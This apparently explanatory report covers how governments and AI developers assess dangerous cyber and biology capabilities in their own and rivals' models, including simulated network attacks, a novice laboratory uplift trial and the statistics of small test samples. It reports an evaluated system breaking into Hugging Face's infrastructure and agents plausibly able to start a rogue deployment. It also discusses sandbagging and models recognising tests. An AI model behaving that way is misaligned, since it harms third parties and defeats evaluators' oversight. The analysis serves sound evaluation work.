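# How governments and AI developers judge dangerous capabilities in their own and rivals' AI systems

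## What is being judged, by whom and on what evidence

Assessing dangerous capabilities in artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out whether a system can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack or helping someone make a biological weapon. This has to happen early enough for the results to change how the developer safeguards and releases the system. Developers assess their own systems, and governments assess those of domestic companies, usually with the companies' consent. Both also try to assess rivals' systems, although rivals choose what to disclose.

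On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model, by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The article declared the lead gone after Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's front-end coding tests.

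A week later the official gets a different assessment from two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they had the model attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest US models reached step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack by itself in one of its ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a very loose estimate of the true success rate, with an exact binomial 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 45%. Moonshot's hosting arrangements had also limited the testers to a selective set of evaluations.

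The official has to advise on rules for American companies without knowing whether the rival is months behind or has nearly caught up. Axios points out that tougher rules could slow those companies just as China accelerates. Looser oversight, however, raises the chance that a dangerous capability gets out. The head of an American laboratory faces a similar problem when test results on a finished model are unclear, and must decide whether to release it, restrict it to a few customers, or speed up work on the next one.

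### What a test measures, and what it leaves out

A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could contribute to severe harm, and a *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a system can do. The simulated network attack is one such test. Scores depend heavily on *elicitation*, which is testers' efforts to draw out a system's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. With a tenth as many tokens, a tester might well have seen no complete attack, and would then have recorded a lower capability for the same model.

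Developers and governments link such results to consequences by defining a *capability threshold* in advance. This is a level of capability at which they say a system needs stronger safeguards. *Safeguards* are measures that limit harm from a capable system, such as training it to refuse some requests, blocking requests with classifiers, restricting access and securing the weights.

Assessments of misuse by people often focus on *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a harmful or dual-use task with an AI system than without it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives internet access without AI as an example of the baseline for an uplift study. The baseline matters because a model can recite many facts about pathogens and still provide little uplift if a search engine would have turned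 up the same facts. The *frontier* is the most capable systems at a given date, and the *public frontier* counts only released systems. Government estimates of how far China trails the United States generally compare public frontiers.

None of these terms covers what a system tends to do, which researchers call its *propensity*. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed propensity separately from capability when it studied AI agents working inside four developers in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), those agents plausibly had both the ability (capability) and the motive (propensity) to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Evidence of capability is weak evidence of propensity, and vice versa.

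An incident in July 2026 shows why a tester wants to know both what a system can do and what it tends to do. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* recounts that a system using OpenAI's models, while undergoing a cyber evaluation, exploited a security loophole to enter the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, and a high score would not have shown that the system would use that skill against a third party. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine propensities and affordances (roughly, what a model's surroundings let it do) as sources of risk, in addition to capabilities.

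A test score alone does not establish risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Both depend on who has access to the system, what they intend, and how well their targets defend themselves. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to attacks on small, weakly defended systems where someone has directed the model to attack and given it initial access.

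A less capable model can pose the greater risk if attackers have freer access to it. The two institutes tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and once the weights are public nobody can withdraw them. An attacker of modest skill may therefore get more practical help from Kimi K3, although it is the weaker model. The institutes did not measure this, and it depends on how well the US models' safeguards hold, but an official who compared only the two step counts, 17 and 28.5, would miss the possibility.

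### The assessors and what each can see

A developer has more evidence about its own models than anyone else. It holds the weights, logs and training history, so it can switch safeguards off, train a model further on a suspect task, or compare it with earlier versions. It also has access to the model before outsiders do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes how companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skills relevant to hacking, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. During such a period, outsiders may not know there is a model to assess.

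Government institutes see what developers agree to show them. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

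This access is real, but it depends on developers' consent. The centre's mandate is to establish voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The White House framework for testing models' hacking capabilities is also voluntary, Stanciuc reported in August (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The work is further limited by the American centre's budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies, with government trying to catch up.

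Independent evaluators get very different levels of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers), and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR calls this access unprecedented. Testers usually get less, and those in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describe sometimes having days with a model where they used to have weeks, and often sharing one rate-limited connection among several teams. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have supplied access and tokens, as METR's *Featured Research* page discloses. Taking no payment removes one conflict of interest, but relying on companies for access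 leaves another. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests released models and estimates quantities such as training cost from largely public information. Bengio and colleagues take their training-cost figures from it. Epoch AI's approach requires less cooperation from companies, but it reveals little about what they have not yet released.

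Unlike the other evaluators, intelligence agencies can investigate what a foreign developer wants to hide. They can compare public material, such as technical papers and chip purchases, with intercepted communications and information from human sources. Very little of this work is published, so outsiders have no good way to judge its quality. Agencies also test domestic models. American media reported in spring 2026 that the National Security Agency had obtained access to Mythos and was testing it, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). CAISI's mandate includes coordinating with the intelligence community, which at least allows secret evidence to be considered alongside test scores.

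### Two ways to be wrong

An assessor can miss a danger that exists or raise an alarm over one that does not. Different people pay for the two mistakes.

When evaluators miss a dangerous capability, outsiders bear most of the harm. In the July incident, Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation, noticed the break-in and shut it down, and OpenAI took another five days to trace the attack to its own test, according to Tech Policy Press. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have too little incentive to prevent many potential harms from AI because those harms affect third parties. A false alarm hurts the developer first, through delayed releases and customers lost to less cautious competitors. Users also go without a useful tool. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": if they act early they may entrench rules that do not work, but evidence about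 a new risk tends to arrive after the easiest time to act.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on who is counting. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous if released as it stands, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Releasing has an expected cost of *pM*, and restricting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

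Suppose a miss causes 20 times the losses of a false alarm. The cut-off for restricting a system is then a 1/21, or about 5%, probability that it is dangerous. If the developer bears all the losses from a false alarm but only a tenth of those from a miss, a miss is only twice as bad for it as a false alarm, and its cut-off rises to 1/3. At a probability of 15%, an official who counts everyone's losses would restrict the system, while a developer that counts only its own would release it, even if they agreed completely about the test result. These figures are invented, and real choices are less binary. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. If such a concern proves unfounded, adding safeguards loses less than withholding the model would have.

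Errors have different consequences when the system being judged is a rival's. An official who underrates a foreign system leaves defenders unprepared for it. Overrating it gives a reason to hurry, which means shorter testing and weaker safeguards on domestic systems. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it, particularly if they believe others are not adopting comparable measures. Overrating a rival's system can therefore cause a country to miss dangerous capabilities in its own.

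### Evidence on one's own system and on a rival's

A developer has extensive evidence about its own system, including what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company, partly for ordinary commercial reasons. But the people who decide how hard to look for dangerous capabilities also have a product to sell, which gives them an interest in what the evidence shows. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

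Evidence about a rival's model is thin even when anyone can download it. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The model was about as capable as American models released some two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected and reported, but on CAISI's own tests, some of them non-public, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of questions therefore made a fourfold difference to the estimated gap. CAISI's figure deserves more weight, since the centre committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty setup. But CAISI is not neutral, because its mandate includes ensuring US dominance of international AI standards.

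The evidence also comes late. Outside testing of a foreign model usually starts when the model is released. By then, the developer may have been using it for some time and may be training its successor. If Moonshot keeps its models in-house for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the best public evidence of Moonshot's capabilities is six weeks out of date when it appears.

A rival can also distort the evidence others see. It may publish its most flattering scores to win customers, or engage in *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a test, to escape attention or export controls. Marketing is enough to explain DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks. American companies have some evidence of their own about foreign developers. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of *distillation*, training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and alleges that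 they used millions of exchanges to do so. A company can look for such traffic in its logs, but this evidence also comes from a competitor.

| | One's own system | A rival's system |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors can examine | Weights, logs, training history | Released models, published scores, intelligence |
| When the evidence arrives | During training and internal use | Mostly at or after release |
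| Who shapes it | A developer with a product to sell | The rival, and assessors with a stake in the race |
| What a miss leads to | Release with weak safeguards | Defenders unprepared |
| What a false alarm leads to | Delay and lost revenue | Haste and thinner testing at home |

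## Testing one's own system for a dangerous capability

A developer cannot directly test whether its model would help someone make a dangerous virus or wreck a company's network, because doing so would mean causing the harm. Testers instead use a *proxy task* that is safe enough to run and simple enough to score. They start with a *threat model*, a description of who might do what with the system. They break the harm into stages, pick the stage where AI help would make the most difference, and build a task that resembles it. Then they measure how well people do without the model, run the model, score it, and infer the real danger from the score. Mistakes made early in this process are hard to notice later, because a badly chosen task produces a score that looks as reliable as any other.

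### From a threat model to a task

A usable threat model specifies the actor, what that person already has, and what they are trying to do. "Hackers might use AI" is too vague to test. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the simulated attacker already has access to a weakly defended company network and directs a model to take it over. In the biology trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the actor is a novice with almost no laboratory experience and no human helper, working on the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

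Any choice of test participants leaves some people out. A trained biologist might get more from a model than a novice would, because the biologist can tell when it is wrong and knows what to ask next. If trained biologists are the people a government should worry about, a test on novices could produce reassuring results even though the model is dangerous.

Most serious harms require an actor to get through several stages in a row. If *p*₁ is the chance of getting through the first stage, *p*₂ the chance of getting through the second having done the first, and so on, then

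P(harm) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

A hypothetical novice might have a 90% chance of getting through the first of three stages, 50% for the second and 5% for the third, which gives a 2.25% chance of getting through all three. A model that made success at the first stage certain would raise this only to 2.5%, whereas one that raised the chance at the third stage to 20% would raise it to 9%. So testers look for the stage that stops most people, then ask whether a model could plausibly help with it.

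Experts can be quite wrong about which stage is hardest. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing in a dish) to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique by working alongside someone who has it. More than half of the novices without AI managed it. Assembling DNA and producing virus particles turned out to be much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. A developer that tested only cell culture would have measured AI's help where novices needed it least. Multiplying the success rates of the stages also fails to account for ways around a stage, such as buying stolen passwords instead of stealing them.

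A test task must be as difficult as the dangerous work it stands in for, but harmless. Hong and colleagues had participants produce an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. Laboratories use this type of virus routinely, and it is not known to cause disease. Tasks can also become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many questions in existing biology benchmarks no longer give useful information about models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions. An average over all the questions would understate those gains because it includes old questions that most models already answer.

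The human baseline serves a different purpose in the two examples. For the network attack, it is the 20-hour estimate, which only indicates the size of the task. In an uplift study, it is a second group of people who work without the model. Keeping that group from using AI is hard now that AI tools are so common. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search engines, but four of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported occasionally using AI tools for study help. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. An internet without AI answers is also becoming an artificial comparison.

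### "The Last Ones"

In "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that UK AISI later used on Kimi K3, the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones so that attempts that stall can get partial credit. The original testers ran each model in a simple loop of reasoning, issuing a command and reading the output. Models could use the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking software. Long attempts produce more text than a model can consider at once, so the setup periodically condensed what had happened so far.

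In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but its attempts were uneven. The three it completed account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average.

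When an attack takes 32 steps, a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can look like a sudden jump in its ability to finish the attack. If the steps were equally hard and independent, which is unrealistic, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30%, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. A developer that counted only finished attacks might therefore see no successes for several generations of models and then many at once, even though each generation had completed more steps than the last.

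UK AISI also gives models capture-the-flag challenges, in which they break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test skills one at a time, so a model can score well on them and still do poorly on the full attack, where it has to remember what it found hours earlier and decide what to try next.

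A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI acknowledged that this left the model's skill against industrial controls largely untested. A summary table that listed only "failed" could easily mislead readers about that skill.

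### What ten attempts can establish

A model's performance varies between attempts, so if it succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could be well above or below 30%. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and any rate in that range is reasonably consistent with the result. If the true rate were 7%, only about 2.5% of ten-attempt tests would produce three or more successes. If it were 65%, about the same share would produce three or fewer.

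If a model completes an attack even once in ten attempts, it can do so under those conditions, but ten failures are only weak evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of attempts, along with the computing needed at UK AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

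| Attempts, all failed | True success rate that would produce this one time in twenty | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.5 billion |
| 10 | 26% | 1 billion |
| 59 | 5% | 5.9 billion |
| 299 | 1% | 29.9 billion |

UK AISI gave several older models only five attempts at the full budget. If a model never got beyond the early steps in those attempts, it is very unlikely to finish the attack 45% of the time, though the count of finished attacks alone would not rule that out. This is a good reason to record how many steps a model completes, as well as whether it finishes.

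Small samples also make it hard to rank models. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview finished three. If two equally good models finished three attempts between them, the same model would have finished all three about one time in five. The average number of steps, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger.

The same caution applies to an update a month later. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, but a gap at least that large would appear between two identical models more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint's three completions in ten attempts at Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, are more persuasive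 evidence of improvement.

The wide interval matters less if the attacker can keep trying. Even at a 7% success rate, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. At 30%, the chance would be 97%. The success rate of a single attempt matters far more if the company notices the first failed attempt and locks the attacker out. The Last Ones has no defenders, so it cannot show which of these situations a real attacker would face.

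More attempts on The Last Ones, a single simulated network, would narrow the interval but would not show how the model does on other networks. The US standards agency NIST makes a related distinction in its statistical guidance, AI 800-3. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and evaluators have to calculate the two differently (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Mythos Preview's April failure on Cooling Tower shows that results on a second network can be quite different.

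### From the simulated network to a real one

The Last Ones has no defenders, which makes it easier than many real targets, but other features of the test may make it harder than a real attack. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expects that it would have done better with a higher limit. A real attacker could also help the model when it got stuck, whereas the test measures what the model does by itself. Nobody has measured how large each of these effects is. UK AISI suitably limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems, as it later did for Kimi K3.

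Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need people who can detect and counter a cyberattack, because simpler settings have become too easy for current models. They concede that such tests cost much more and that the result depends on how good the defenders are. A low score might mean a weak model or an excellent security team, and testers would have to vary the defenders to find out which.

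Results also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one is assuming that nothing important changed in between, and the Cooling Tower results, a month apart, are evidence against making that assumption casually.

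### Novices in a laboratory

A model cannot grow cells, so testing it by itself leaves out much of what makes biology difficult. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomised controlled trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

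The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, which biologists call reverse genetics. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced virus particles and measured RNA. They got objectives and a stocked laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers registered in advance that their main outcome would be completion of all three middle tasks. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

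Four people (5.2%) in the model group completed the three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The risk ratio, the model group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the interval allows the model group's true rate to be anything from under 2% to about 17%. The models could have seriously reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them, so it would be a mistake to report that "AI gave novices no help". Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

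The result is imprecise because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and chose the number of participants to give the trial a 90% chance (its *power*) of detecting a difference that large. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. A standard approximation suggests that 80% power to detect that doubling would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

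The other results suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this pooled analysis after the main result had proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. Together, these results suggest that the models gave novices modest help. A very large effect looks unlikely, but a doubling of the likelihood of success remains possible.

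Whether partial progress matters also depends on the threat model. Getting a few steps further is of little use to someone who gives up after eight weeks, but someone with a year might go on to finish.

### Why later models need their own trial

The trial's models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. All of these models are well behind the 2026 frontier, and newer models may not share their weaknesses. For DNA assembly, participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make significantly fewer errors in this kind of analysis. DNA assembly was one of the tasks that stopped most participants, so a model that did it reliably could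 change the overall result substantially.

Other obstacles may be harder to overcome. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. A smarter model would not automatically solve these problems, though users may become more skilled or better software may guide them.

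This reasoning could let people dismiss any reassuring result, since there will always be a newer model. Repeating the trial with the same tasks would at least allow each result to be compared with the last, but this is slow and expensive when the trial takes eight weeks and models change every few months. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies. The emerging solutions it documents include standard libraries of tasks and carefully versioned testing software, both of which would make repetition cheaper.

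Even a perfect repetition of the trial would differ from a real attempt. Hong and colleagues made the trial easier by excluding the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and by letting people attempt the tasks separately instead of making one product from start to finish. But participants could not work on the problem at home or ask another person for help, both of which a determined actor could do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

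### Cheaper tests of uplift

Studies done on a computer cost much less. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, compared novices with and without language models on written biology tasks. Those with models did better on nearly all the tasks and beat experts on several benchmarks. Nearly 90% of them said the models' safeguards had not meaningfully hindered them.

The computer study and the laboratory trial measured different things, so their results are compatible. A novice can succeed at a written task largely by passing on what the model wrote, but in a laboratory the novice still has to keep the cells alive. The computer study is therefore better evidence about access to knowledge than about the ability to make anything, and a developer that used it alone would probably overestimate how much a novice could do.

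Official guidance on such studies is still at an early stage. On 24 November 2026, NIST published the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) and invited comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, as it does in CAISSI.

The centre's earlier work suggests why uplift needs separate treatment. At the start of 2026 it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on tests that run without human participants. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft advises evaluators to state first what they want to measure and how they will use the result. It also warns that automated benchmarks work less well when a person is part of the process, which is always the case in an uplift study.

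Scale AI built DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, with CAISSI. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) says that experts from CAISSI and elsewhere in the US government informed its scope and question categories. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, whose answers could serve either legitimate research or harmful work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale kept the questions from developers so that models could not have trained on them.

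Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. With six hundred questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way if the questions are independent, far smaller than with ten network attacks. But the score only measures how often a model answers correctly. Estimating uplift would also require an internet-only baseline and some evidence that a novice could use the answers.

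DualChem also tests whether models recognise that a question is dual-use and how they respond. The models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed significantly from those of experts. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. This finding concerns safeguards and propensity more than capability, so a developer should keep it separate from the accuracy score. If better training taught a model to refuse the worst questions, its measured accuracy could fall even though its knowledge of chemistry had not changed.

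## Checking whether a low score can be trusted

Most faults in a capability test lower the score, as refusals can on DualChem. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because it ran out of tokens, lacked a tool, refused to continue or held back. A score is therefore normally a *lower bound* on capability, meaning that the model can do at least this much and possibly a lot more. The main exceptions are memorised answers and cheating, which can raise a score above the model's real ability.

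*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that watching a model's behaviour can't establish an upper limit on its abilities unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. A developer that cites test scores alone as proof of inability is therefore assuming cooperation. The paper describes a possibility, but the best-documented causes of low scores are more mundane, and testers can check for most of them.

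### Too few tokens, too little help

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration. It cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, the elicitation affected results much more than the model version did.

The clearest evidence concerns token budgets. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular, another evaluator, gave models far more tokens or turns than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.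 At that rate, another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would take 200 million.

An attempt at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost around $10,000, which a government or a large developer can easily afford.

Small token budgets distort trends as well as scores. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a skilled human an hour and billions for work that takes a week, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. When the institute raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14. The estimated trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper. Unless the institute has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure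 is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it earlier in the year.

Evaluators can check a low score by raising the token budget until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to use this method to define "minimum informative budgets". More tokens do not always help, and on one healthcare benchmark models reached a plateau within the usual budget. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that a plateau reflects the testing protocol, and that other tools or ways of dividing up the tokens might still produce larger gains.

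Further training can raise a score too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model on a single correct worked example, and its accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks rose by 10 percentage points. Nobody had taught that model to hide its abilities. Ordinary testing had failed to draw out its best performance, which can also happen when one country tests another's model.

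### Refusals

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30. It scores 40% on the whole test and 57% on the questions it attempted. Neither figure is a good estimate of its knowledge if it mostly refuses the hardest or most dangerous questions. Testers should report refusals separately and repeat the test on a version of the model that does not refuse.

Developers and some outside testers can test models with safeguards removed. AISI turns off companies' cyber classifiers and lets models use the open internet, as a human attacker would. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, switching off a classifier does not remove any tendency to hold back that the model learned in training. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained to stop refusing explicitly could still underperform in ways that are harder to notice. A tester who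 only checks for refusals might therefore miss weak answers that have the same cause.

### Tests that strong models have outgrown

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so it is very hard to say how much further their abilities extend.

The arithmetic shows why. Evaluators estimate a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, by fitting a curve to results on tasks of different lengths. A simple version is

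*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Imagine a model that completes 95% of 12-hour tasks, the longest in its test. If *b* is 1, *h* is 228 hours, and if *b* is 2, *h* is only 52 hours. Both curves predict more than 99% success on one-hour tasks, so results on short tasks hardly help to choose between them. The tester needs longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to build.

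Impossible tasks can make a model look less capable than it is. ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Its creators had already suspected that some tasks could not be solved. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect model would score about 78%, and a model that scored 70% would have solved about nine-tenths of the solvable tasks.

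### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

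In that experiment, researchers asked models directly whether they were being tested, but training can also make models raise the possibility unprompted. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, rose from 20% to 80% over training. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so their levels are not comparable. Counts of what a model writes about being tested are likely to be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

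A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for capability tests mainly because it would let the model underperform selectively or look for ways to cheat. Awareness does not by itself lower a score, and a model that recognises a hacking test might even try harder. Awareness does more damage to tests of propensity, which aim to measure how a model behaves when it is unaware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested.

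Testers can make tasks more realistic and read the model's reasoning. Those with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activity, where the distinction between tests and real use shows up. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* detected this distinction in all six models it examined. Other researchers have weakened this internal signal and found that models behaved differently. A capability score is more trustworthy if it holds up when testers weaken the signal, but testers with only ordinary customer access cannot run this check.

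### Deliberate underperformance

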